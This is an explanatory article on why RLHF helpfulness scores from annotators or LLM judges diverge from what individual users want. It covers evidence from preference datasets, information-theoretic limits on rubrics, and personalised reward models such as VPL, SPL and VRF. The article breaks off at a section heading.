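# Closing the gap between an evaluator's and a user's idea of helpfulness: user-conditioned rewards, rubrics and simulated users

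## Why can a response satisfy the evaluator and still fail the user?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers first train a model on a very large body of documents, then train it further to be helpful. The helpfulness scores used in this second stage usually come from a paid annotator, a domain expert or another language model, rather than from the person who will use the assistant. Training then makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

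The *user* is the person whose request the assistant answers. The *evaluator* is the person or system that scores responses for training. An evaluator may give a high score to a thorough answer that a hurried user never finishes, or to financial advice that is sound for most people but ruinous for this user. The *evaluator-user gap* is the difference between what the evaluator scores as helpful and what the user finds helpful.

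Researchers have tried to narrow the gap between evaluator and user by accounting for the user in the score. Some build scoring models that take in a user's past choices or a description of the user's circumstances. Others write a separate list of criteria for each request, or have a language model play the user. But someone still has to write the profile, the criteria or the simulated user's instructions, and that person's guesses may just replace the annotator's. It is still unclear how much information about real users reaches the score in any of these methods.

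### How an assistant learns from judgments

The usual training data consists of preference pairs, in which an annotator has marked one of two responses to a prompt as chosen and the other as rejected. In *Lecture 8* of his course on this kind of training, Lambert explains that comparisons are useful because people can tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one, and because many requests (a poem, a kind reply) have no correct answer to check against. Annotators often record how much better one response is on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers mostly reduce this to chosen and rejected before training.

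A reward model turns the pairs into scores. It is a model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 50%. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by three points, 95%. Fitting the reward model minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs, which widens the lead of chosen responses over rejected ones.

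The assistant then trains against this score. In this role it is the *policy*: it writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the model it started as. In the notation of Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, the policy π should maximise, for each prompt,

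E[r(response)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting model, KL measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular simplification, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the policy directly to the pairs without a separate reward model, but it also assumes one reward function for everybody. The reward r depends only on the prompt and the response, and neither formula has a term for the user.

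Human labels are slow and expensive, so annotators are often replaced by an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare responses. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites the best-known result in favour of LLM judges, an agreement of over 80% with human preferences on general chat tasks. It also notes that the order of the two responses can sway a judge and that judges favour their own text. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 assistant responses. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the average crowdworker at α = 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement, while single crowdworkers agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. An LLM judge can therefore be a decent substitute for a panel of outsiders, but these results don't measure its agreement with a user.

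A response can satisfy the evaluator and still fail the user for three reasons: the evaluator is a different person, the evaluator doesn't know the user's goals and situation, and a single score averages over users who disagree. These causes are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. For example, telling the evaluator more about the user's situation may help with the second cause, but it doesn't address disagreement among users while they all share one score.

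### Someone other than the user judges

A first-person label is a judgment by the user who made the request, while a third-party label is a judgment by someone else on that user's behalf. Paid annotation produces third-party labels, and Lambert lists as an open question in the field whether labels that people give at work carry over to end users. Outsiders can hardly check this because the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting on their annotators' backgrounds after 2022, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes.

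Search engine researchers encountered the problem before chat assistants were common. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) recruited 51 university students and staff, who brought their own questions to a conversational search service. Twenty-five other people acted as the system because no software was good enough at the time. The users rated each turn and each whole dialog from 0 to 4, and the study kept 1,131 dialogs. Nine outside annotators, in groups of three, then read the dialogs and rated them as if they were the user.

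When all three annotators gave a dialog the same grade, the user had given that grade 62% of the time. When the annotators split two to one, the user agreed with the majority 48% of the time and with the dissenter 37%. If "satisfied" and "highly satisfied" are counted as one grade, the user agreed with unanimous annotators in 91% of dialogs and with two-to-one majorities in 68%. So the annotators could mostly tell a good dialog from a bad one but were poor at telling good from very good. Preference pairs often require that finer distinction, because both responses may come from the same capable model.

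Chu and colleagues also let the annotators revise their grades, the second time after seeing what the other two had written. Agreement among the annotators rose from κ = −0.13 to 0.40 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), while exact agreement with the user rose from 33% to 36%. (These percentages are lower than the earlier ones, presumably because this comparison covers only disputed dialogs.) When a user had rated two dialogs differently, the annotators' merged grades put them in the same order as the user 71% of the time before revision and 68% after. The annotators were converging on each other, so a developer who took their rising agreement as a sign of quality would have been misled.

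The largest disagreements between users and annotators had mundane causes. In 33 dialogs their ratings were at least two grades apart, and in 29 of these the user was less satisfied. A reason was given for 21 of the 29. In 11 it was length, with eight answers too short for the user and three too long. The other reasons included slow replies, an aggressive tone and out-of-date information.

These earlier examples involve people rather than machines. The closest recent equivalent for machines is *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which used 6,474 assistant turns that 90 users had rated from 1 to 5 in their own Chinese conversations about recipes, gifts, travel and learning a skill. Five kinds of LLM judge that had no data about the user gave scores that correlated with the users' ratings at between 0.13 and 0.21. Reusing the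 same user's rating of a similar turn in an earlier task reached 0.33, and a judge given a summary of the user's past ratings reached 0.36.

These numbers somewhat understate how well outside judges do. Some people often give fives and others rarely do, and a judge without the user's history cannot correct for that habit even if it ranks the responses just as the user would. The judges also all ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model. GPT-5.4-mini, given user history, reached a correlation of 0.42 on a subset of 20 users, so model size accounts for some of the shortfall, but that correlation is still weak.

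A second study, *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), asked real users what they liked and disliked in reports from a personalised research tool. Four LLM judges, which the study describes as strong, then had to predict those reactions from worked examples and the users' own papers. The test paired each disliked output with two liked ones, so always answering "liked" would be right about two times in three. None of the judges beat that kind of baseline. They failed despite having a fair amount of information about the users, which suggests that not being the user is a handicap in itself.

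Evidence from outside AI assistants supports the same conclusion. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people and asked the writers which of 27 emotions, or none, each post expressed. Five language models and six other people then labelled every post. Three of the six people shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. The study compared their labels with the writers' own using F1, which combines the share of the writer's emotions that a labeller caught with the share of the labeller's picks that were right (1 is perfect). Annotators from the writer's group scored 0.32, those from other groups 0.28 and the language models 0.40. The models scored higher because they caught 50% of the emotions, compared with 29% for annotators from the writer's group and 24% for the others,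 while about the same share of their picks were right. The test is hard because the 28 labels overlap, and recognising an emotion in a post is different from judging whether a user is satisfied with an answer. But people who evaluate an assistant's responses must also infer from a few lines of text what somebody else had in mind, and in this study belonging to the writer's demographic group helped only a little.

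People and models that judge on a user's behalf often disagree with each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators chose which of two systems the user in a dialogue would find more satisfying. Two annotators agreed in 47.4% of ratings, and an annotator and an LLM judge agreed in 59.0%. Ties explain part of the disagreement, since annotators called a tie in 22% of ratings and the LLM judges hardly ever did. But a third-party label evidently depends a good deal on who supplied it.

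An outside judge can also be right where the user is wrong. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) traces users' ratings more to their expectations than to the model's performance. In *GAUGE* (2026), three raters who were not the users themselves were satisfied with 40 conversations, but an automatic check found that 23 of these had failed at their task. These findings are a good reason to check facts and task success separately, and to expect harm from training on approval alone, but they don't help an outside judge know what the user wanted.

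### The judge lacks the user's goals and situation

Even if the evaluator shared the user's tastes exactly, the prompt would still leave out information the evaluator needs. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) uses the question "Is coffee good for you?" as its example. A person with a heart condition and a person choosing a breakfast drink need different answers, and an evaluator who sees only the question has to imagine one of them. Two evaluators who imagine different people will prefer different responses without either making a mistake.

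In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much the missing information can matter. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and personal finance that anyone might ask. People with professional experience in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each response from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user whose profile it was given.

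The responses scored about 5, "safe", for a generic user. When the evaluator saw a high-vulnerability profile, the same responses scored about 3, "somewhat unsafe". With a medium-vulnerability profile, scores fell by about one point on health questions and hardly changed on finance questions. To test whether users could close this gap by mentioning what matters, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal facts to the prompt. The gap did not fully close, whether they chose the facts by what professionals thought relevant or by what users said they would disclose.

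The study is exploratory. The clients were imaginary, the judge was a language model, and nobody validated its scores against human experts on a large scale. The judge might also give any answer a lower score when the client's profile describes many misfortunes. But including a profile does not in itself lower the score, since answers to low-vulnerability clients scored 5 to 6. The study probably supports only the direction of the effect, which was the same for all three assistants in both fields.

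The missing context can even reverse which assistant looks better. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) rewrote benchmark prompts to suit personas such as a beginner or an advanced programmer, then had LLM judges compare models' answers. GPT-5.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o on the original prompts for the beginner and intermediate personas, but the judges strongly preferred it for every persona on the rewritten prompts. Neutral paraphrases mostly left the results unchanged, so the shift in the LLM judges' preferences came from fitting the prompts to the personas.

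### One score averages users who disagree

The remaining cause is that users want different things, which would be a problem even if every label came from a well-informed user about their own request. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that RLHF assumes pooling the labels recovers the true signal wherever annotators disagree. This is reasonable if disagreement is error. But one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose, an example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and then there is no single true signal to recover.

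Suppose 60% of users want a short answer to a prompt and 40% want a long one. A shared reward model gives each answer one score, so it ranks the same answer first for everyone. That ranking matches the preference of 60% of users if the short answer comes first, and 40% if the long one does. Collecting more labels can't raise the maximum above 60%, because the score doesn't depend on who is asking.

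Training then tends to amplify the majority's preference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60/40 split gives the short answer a reward lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. Suppose the starting model writes short and long answers equally often, and β is 0.1. The policy that maximises the objective above then favours the short answer by odds of e^(0.41/0.1), roughly 58 to 1. The assistant therefore writes short answers about 98% of the time, although only 60% of users prefer them. Varying the answers at random would not solve the problem either, because a policy that wrote short answers 60% of the time would give only 52% of users what they wanted.

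Preference pairs also don't record how strongly a user prefers one answer to another. Suppose the 60% value the short answer 3 points above the long one, while the 40% value the long answer 6 points above the short one. The long answer has the higher average reward, by 0.6 points (0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 3), yet about 57% of the recorded choices will favour the short one. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that nobody can learn the average reward across types of user from anonymous preference pairs. They also show that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of users who each follow their own Bradley-Terry model.

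*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures how common such disagreement is in real preference data, using the individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). Leaving aside cases where everyone had at most a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted their causes into ten categories in four classes. One pair can have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

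| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
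| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length is the leading source of disagreement in both datasets, as it was in the search dialogs of Chu and colleagues. One MultiPref prompt is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. These annotators were third parties, so their disagreements are only indirect evidence about users, but they do show that most disagreement has little to do with carelessness.

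Reward modelling still treats disagreement between annotators as carelessness. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the majority label for each pair, as is usual, and tested them on held-out pairs. On MultiPref, the average predicted probability for the favoured response was 0.79 when annotators agreed and 0.80 when they disagreed. Training on every individual label instead lowered both figures to about 0.67. A policy trained on such scores is therefore pushed towards the favoured response as strongly on matters of taste as on matters of consensus.

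Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, found a related weakness in a small reward model that was widely used at the time. For 150 pairs of responses, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had a single correct answer and at 0.57 when it had several. Both studies tested models that are now old, but the training method has changed less than the models. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) still describes fitting a single reward to pooled judgments as the standard pipeline.

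Replacing the annotators with LLM judges does not remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that common LLM-judge methods also pick a clear winner on prompts where people disagree about which response is better. These methods penalised some responses that asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request.

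## How can one tell whether a reward contains information about the user?

Researchers usually judge a personalised reward model, whose score depends partly on data about a particular user, by how often it predicts which of two responses that user chose. High accuracy doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the user. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested several personalised models on PRISM, a dataset of choices by about 1,400 people. The best predicted 74.3% of held-out choices, while an ordinary reward model with no user data predicted 77.9%, presumably because people agree about many pairs of responses.

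Three tests are more informative than accuracy alone. The *source test* is to trace who produced each input to the reward and whether that person or model had any contact with the user. The *sensitivity test* is to reverse the user's preferences and check whether the reward changes with them. The *outcome test* is to check whether real users prefer the assistant trained on the reward. A reward can pass one test and fail another. For example, a reward model passes the source test but fails the sensitivity test if its inputs include the user's real choices but its scores don't depend on them.

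### Tracing the inputs

A user's past choices and a description that the user wrote both pass the source test. A profile that an annotator imagined fails it, however lifelike the profile is. A summary that a language model wrote from the user's conversations partly passes, because it mixes real information about the user with the model's guesses.

Much research on personalised rewards relies on artificial users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests its methods on three widely used benchmarks. In two of them, each "user" is a rule applied to existing ratings. One user always prefers the response rated higher for helpfulness, and another the response rated higher for honesty. In the third, PersonalLLM, each user is a different weighted mix of ten reward models. These benchmarks are useful because the right answer is always known. But a method that recovers a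 fixed rule from four examples may still fail with a person, whose choices are less consistent and depend on more than one quality.

### Processing cannot add information about the user

Information theory gives the source test a formal basis. The mutual information I(U; D) between a user's preferences U and some data D is the average amount by which knowing D reduces uncertainty about U. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one fair coin toss, and it is zero when U and D are independent. Suppose a developer computes a reward R from D, and nothing else connects R to the user. The data-processing inequality then states:

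I(U; R) ≤ I(U; D)

A reward R computed from data D can't contain more information about the user than D does, however sophisticated the computation. Anyone who has D could compute R, so R would add nothing to what they can infer about the user.

*Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) applies the inequality to personal assistants. However much general knowledge an assistant has, its information about a particular user can come only from what it has observed of that user. A better model can extract more of the information in those observations, but it cannot add information about the user that they don't contain.

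Talebirad and colleagues count the user's requests among the observations, which matters here because a prompt is evidence about the person who wrote it. A question about infant sleep probably comes from a parent. To find out what a reward adds, one therefore has to compare users who send the same prompt. If X is the prompt, the inequality becomes:

I(U; R | X) ≤ I(U; D | X)

If a language model writes a rubric (a list of criteria for judging responses) from the prompt alone, D contains only X, so the right-hand side is zero. The rubric is independent of the user given the prompt, so two users who type the same words get the same rubric, or rubrics that differ only by chance. This is also true if a larger model or a human expert writes the rubric from the prompt. But if the rubric's author could also read the user's earlier conversations, these would be part of D, and the rubric could carry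 information about the user.

### The 60/40 example in bits

The earlier example, in which 60% of the users who send a prompt want a short answer and 40% want a long one, is constructed, and so are the numbers that follow. Before the developer knows anything about a user except the prompt, the uncertainty about that user's type is

H(type) = −0.6 · log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 · log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.442 + 0.529 ≈ 0.97 bits

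Suppose the developer obtains a profile that labels each user "short" or "long", and that the label is correct for 80% of the users of each type. The users then divide as follows:

| | Profile: short | Profile: long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wants short | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| User wants long | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The mutual information is the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains when the type is known:

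I(type; profile) = (−0.56 · log₂ 0.56 − 0.44 · log₂ 0.44) − (−0.8 · log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 · log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.990 − 0.722 ≈ 0.27 bits

A reward that follows the profile ranks the right answer first for 0.48 + 0.32 = 80% of users. The earlier maximum was 60%, reached by ranking the short answer first for everybody. A prompt-only rubric provides 0 bits of information about the user's type, so it can't exceed 60%.

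Personalisation takes users who want long answers from 0% to 80%, but those who want short answers drop from 100% to 80% because the profile mislabels a fifth of them. A majority can therefore be worse off even when the average improves.

More information doesn't always mean more agreement. If the profile were correct for only 60% of each type, it would still carry about 0.03 bits, but following it would satisfy 0.36 + 0.24 = 60% of users, no more than ignoring it. A profile that was always wrong would carry the full 0.97 bits, and a reward that followed it would satisfy nobody. Talebirad and colleagues make the general point that an action can depend on the user's state without helping the user. The inequality can therefore show that a reward has no information about the user, but not that a reward uses its information well.

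### What a rubric can contribute without knowing the user

A prompt-only rubric may still improve on a single overall score, because it can make better use of what the prompt reveals. Suppose a student asks for an explanation of photosynthesis and mentions an exam in an hour. A judge who gives one overall score may overlook the exam and favour the most thorough answer. If the rubric includes the criterion "can be read in five minutes", the judge has to take the student's limited time into account.

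Mutual information does not register this kind of help, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with an encrypted message. In principle it contains the same information as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. They therefore define information relative to a set V of prediction methods that the observer is able to use:

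I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The first term is the uncertainty about Y under the best method in V with no input, and the second is the uncertainty under the best method in V with X as input. Decrypting the message raises the difference between the two terms, so in Xu and colleagues' terms computation can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, since processing only makes existing information easier to use. Likewise, a rubric can help a judge take the exam into account only if the student mentioned it.

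A rubric's author may also have population-level information, which is knowledge of how users in general behave, rather than individual-level information about this user. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing may have learned that most people who send a certain prompt want a short answer. In the 60/40 example, knowing this rather than assuming the opposite raises agreement by 20 percentage points, as much as the profile did, without using information about any individual.

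*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) expresses the distinction as one between the probability that an unknown user prefers response y to y′ on prompt x, P(y ≻ y′ | x), and the probability that a known user h does, P(y ≻ y′ | x, h). Learning the second requires the usual training data plus an anonymous code for the rater who made each choice. Even then, the recorded choices are individual-level information only about the raters who made them. For a new user, they are population-level information until that user supplies some data too.

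Rater codes can also improve population-level information, since anonymous preference pairs don't reveal the average reward across types of user. Shirali and colleagues show that a partial correction is possible if each choice comes with one other choice by the same person, because the two together help to estimate how much users differ.

Population-level information can easily be mistaken for knowledge of the individual. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,784 people who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. GPT-4.1 received each person's answers and responded as that person in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. The paper then compared the model's responses with the person's own. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the two responses, as a share of the response scale. The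 correlation measures how well the model predicted which people would give higher answers than others.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Nearly 90% of the improvement over random answers came without any data about the person. The full set of answers did not significantly improve accuracy over the demographic facts, but it did raise the correlation. Accuracy and correlation can diverge because a model can rank people correctly and still miss their actual answers. Suppose two people would answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Predictions of 3 and 3 and predictions of 3 and 5 both miss by one point per person, but only the second pair shows who would give the higher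 answer.

These were survey questions, and a person's reactions to an assistant may be easier or harder to predict. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but performance remained modest. Their comparison is a good template for testing rewards, because an accuracy of 0.748 would look impressive if they had not also reported the accuracy of a model that received no information about the person.

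### Reversing the user's preferences

Wang and colleagues' procedure is an example of the sensitivity test. A reward model receives four of a user's past preference pairs and predicts which of two new responses the user prefers. The researchers then swap the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in some or all of the past pairs, leave the responses unchanged, and run the prediction again. The flip rate is the share of initially correct predictions that change. Reward models that simply read the past pairs as part of their input kept their original prediction in about 86% of cases.

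A low flip rate is a fault only if the reversal should have changed the answer. If the pairs reversed in the history differ in length but the new pair differs in honesty, the user's choice may well stay the same. Wang and colleagues therefore kept a reversal only if it met three conditions: the original history pointed clearly to one response, at least one of the benchmark's users fitted the altered history, and every user who fitted it preferred the other response. They could check these conditions because the users were constructed and followed known rules.

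With real people, nobody knows the rule behind their preferences, so the test has to be looser. One option is to replace a user's record with that of someone who chose differently, keep everything else fixed, and check whether the scores shift in favour of the response that the other person preferred. The direction matters because a reward can change for irrelevant reasons. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that raw user profiles made the judgments of standard reward models worse, since these models had not been trained on profiles. Some scores should also stay the same after the swap. For example, a response with a wrong drug dose should not be rewarded just because the new user prefers a different answer length.

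The sensitivity test can't replace the source test. A reward may respond perfectly to a profile that a language model invented, but by the data-processing inequality it still contains no information about the real user.

### Asking the users

Even a reward with accurate information about the user may not produce a better assistant, partly because the assistant needs that information too. If it has only the prompt when it answers, its responses can depend on the user only through the prompt, whatever information the reward contained during training. In the 60/40 example, the assistant would need the profile when it answers to reach 80%. Training a separate assistant for each user would also work, but Rezk and colleagues consider this too expensive at scale. They instead tested methods in which a personalised reward model steers a shared assistant's choice of words as it writes.

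Rezk and colleagues tested whether better reward models led to better writing by having an assistant write titles for researchers' abstracts and measuring how many words each title shared with the one the researcher had chosen. With a 7-billion-parameter assistant, reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points produced almost identical overlap, between 45.9 and 46.0 on a scale of 100. One method's reward model scored its own steered output above the unsteered output in nearly every case, although the steered titles overlapped slightly less with the real ones. The reward models were small, and a user might like a title that shares few words with their own. Still, the result is a strong reason not to use a reward model's accuracy, or the scores it gives its own output, in place of the outcome test.

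LLM judges are also a poor substitute. *P-GenRM* (2026) trains assistants with a personalised reward model, then uses GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how well the assistants' responses suit each user's past preferences. These ratings are third-party labels, so they raise the same doubts as the annotators' labels that personalisation was supposed to improve on.

If real users prefer a personalised assistant to the original one, the new training may have made it better for everybody. A more telling comparison is with an assistant that had the same training and the same kind of profiles, but ones belonging to other users. Only a preference for the assistant with the correct profiles is evidence that information about individual users made the difference.

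## How does a reward model learn a user's preferences from past choices?

A personalised reward model can use almost the same loss as a shared one. The only change is an extra input, z, which stands for data about the user:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺ | z) − r(x, y⁻ | z))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the response the user chose, and y⁻ is the one they rejected. Because z differs between users, the model can fit opposite choices on the same prompt. But the formula doesn't force the scores to depend on z, and if they don't, it reduces to the ordinary loss.

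The main difficulty is that one person supplies very little data. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon et al., 2026) reports an average of 5.7 conversations per person in PRISM. That is too little data to fit a reward model from scratch. The methods below therefore learn from many users in advance and use a new user's choices only to work out where that user fits among them.

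Training usually imitates this situation by producing z from some of a user's comparisons and computing the loss on the others. If the same comparison were used for both, z could encode the user's choice in it.

### A code inferred from a few comparisons

Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL) in 2024, and it has become a standard baseline. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe its two parts. An encoder reads the user's comparisons and outputs a bell curve, with a mean and a variance, for each coordinate of a vector z. A decoder then takes the prompt, a response and a z drawn at random from those curves, and returns a score. Training maximises the following, averaged over users h:

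E[log P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x, z)] − β · KL(q(z | D_h) ‖ N(0, I))

D_h is the user's set of comparisons, q(z | D_h) is the encoder's distribution for that user, and N(0, I) is a standard bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. The first term is the conditional loss with its sign reversed. The second is a penalty for moving a user's distribution away from the standard one, and β sets its weight. (This β has nothing to do with the β in the policy's objective.)

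The penalty discourages the encoder from memorising each user's comparisons, but it also penalises any information z carries about them. Averaged over users, the KL term is at least as large as the mutual information between the comparisons and z. Each unit of information about the user therefore adds at least β to the penalty, and including it improves the training objective only if it improves the predictions by more than that.

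Early in training, the decoder often learns to ignore z, because z is still mostly noise and the prompt and responses alone are enough to predict many choices. Once the scores barely depend on z, a more informative z would not improve the predictions, so only the penalty still affects the encoder, pushing every user's mean to 0 and variance to 1. This is *posterior collapse*, a known failure of the variational autoencoders on which VPL is modelled. A collapsed model is in effect a shared reward model, so it passes the source test but fails the sensitivity test.

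Kim and Kim saw VPL collapse even in a toy problem with a single prompt about pets. All the simulated users liked birds best and rabbits least, but two groups disagreed about whether dogs were better than cats. VPL predicted 99.7% of choices with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 75.3% with an 8-billion-parameter one, probably because a stronger decoder can predict choices better without z. Kim and Kim also built a harder dataset from GPT-4's ratings, in which each simulated user cares about one of four qualities, such as honesty or helpfulness. On this dataset, VPL collapsed in all six settings they tried and predicted about 57% of choices, the same as a shared model.

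Their remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), gives every user a fictitious opposite who made the reverse of each choice. Kim and Kim had noticed that when VPL worked, the means for a user and that user's opposite were mirror images, while the variances were alike. After a collapse, both the means and the variances were the same. SPL therefore adds a loss that favours the mirrored pattern:

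½ · (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½ · (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here μ is the vector of means, ℓ the vector of log-variances, and η a small weight. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, so the first part reaches zero only if reversing the choices reverses the means. SPL also lets z follow more complicated distributions than a bell curve and gives z a more direct influence on the score.

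With up to eight comparisons per user, SPL raised accuracy on the four-quality dataset to 61.6% with the smaller Llama and 62.2% with the larger. When Kim and Kim supplied only two to four comparisons to the smaller model, SPL's lead over a shared model fell from 4.5 points to 1.2. Removing the mirror loss lowered accuracy by 3 points on the smaller model but only 0.1 on the larger. The mirror loss may therefore matter less than you would expect from SPL's name, although another part of SPL also uses the reversed choices and may have compensated for the removal.

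To detect collapse, Kim and Kim count the coordinates of z whose mean varies across users. This count is a useful warning sign, but a code can vary across users and still barely help. In one setting on an easier dataset with two qualities, VPL beat a shared model by only 0.1 points, even though 88% of its coordinates varied.

Adding a new user takes very little computation with this approach. The language model reads the user's comparisons once, and the encoder converts the result into z. Lee and colleagues timed the encoder step at 0.2 milliseconds for VPL.

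### A weighting of shared reward functions

Reward factorisation restricts what z can be. The model learns K reward functions that all users share, φ₁ to φ_K, and describes each user only by how much weight each function gets:

r_u(x, y) = w₁ · φ₁(x, y) + … + w_K · φ_K(x, y)

This invented example has two users, Ana and Ben, and two reward functions, one for brevity and one for detail. A short answer scores 2 for brevity and 0 for detail, and a long answer scores 0 for brevity and 2 for detail.

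| | Weight on brevity | Weight on detail | Short answer | Long answer | Predicted chance of choosing short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 77% |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 31% |

The same two functions rank the answers in opposite orders for Ana and Ben, and the developer stores only two numbers for each user. But the model can't represent a preference that no mixture of its functions expresses. If Ben wants long answers about his health and short ones about everything else, no pair of weights fits him, because the weights stay the same from prompt to prompt. The model would need a function that treats health questions differently.

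Users don't announce their weights, so the developer has to infer them. Earlier methods such as LoRe and PReF fit them to each new user's choices by gradient descent. Lee and colleagues argue that this wastes what is known about other users and treats a guess from three comparisons as confidently as one from thirty. In their method, Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), an encoder turns each comparison into a bell curve with mean m and variance v, then combines the curves so that the more certain ones count for more:

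m_u = Σ(mᵢ / vᵢ) / Σ(1 / vᵢ),  v_u = 1 / Σ(1 / vᵢ)

Each reward function also has a bell curve in the same space. The closer the user's curve is to a function's curve, the more weight that function gets. Other users' choices determined where the functions lie, so VRF also uses their data to model this user's preferences.

Under the formula for v_u, contradictory choices look as certain as consistent ones. Two comparisons with means of 1 and variances of 1 combine into a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. If the means are 1 and −1, the combined mean is 0 but the variance is still 0.5. The contradiction can show up in the weights, though, because a user who falls between two functions gets some weight on each.

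VRF's loss then moves the prediction closer to 50% by dividing the chosen response's lead by √(1 + π · s² / 8), where s² measures how much the lead varies across the functions. For Ana, the short answer leads by 2 on brevity and trails by 2 on detail, so with her weights its overall lead is 1.2. This gives s² = 0.8 · (2 − 1.2)² + 0.2 · (−2 − 1.2)² = 2.56, which lowers the predicted chance that she chooses the short answer from 77% to 70%. If all her weight were on brevity, s² would be zero and the division would not change the prediction.

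On PRISM, VRF correctly predicted 61.6% of choices by people who were not in the training data, compared with 60.2% for a shared reward model. Its probabilities were also more reliable, with the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies falling from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points over all users. The gain in accuracy was larger on PersonalLLM, from 90.5% to 95.1%, but the simulated users there are weighted mixes of ten reward models, which is exactly the form that factorisation assumes.

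Lee and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons from one to nine. VRF led throughout, and with a single comparison its margin over the best competitor was widest, at 1.9 points. One choice gives little information about a person, so much of VRF's accuracy in that case presumably comes from what it learned from other users. Working out a new user's weights took 0.6 milliseconds, against 83 to 114 for the methods that use gradient descent. For a million users, that is about 10 minutes rather than 23 to 32 hours, not counting the time the language model needs to read the comparisons.

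### A starting point that a few comparisons can adjust

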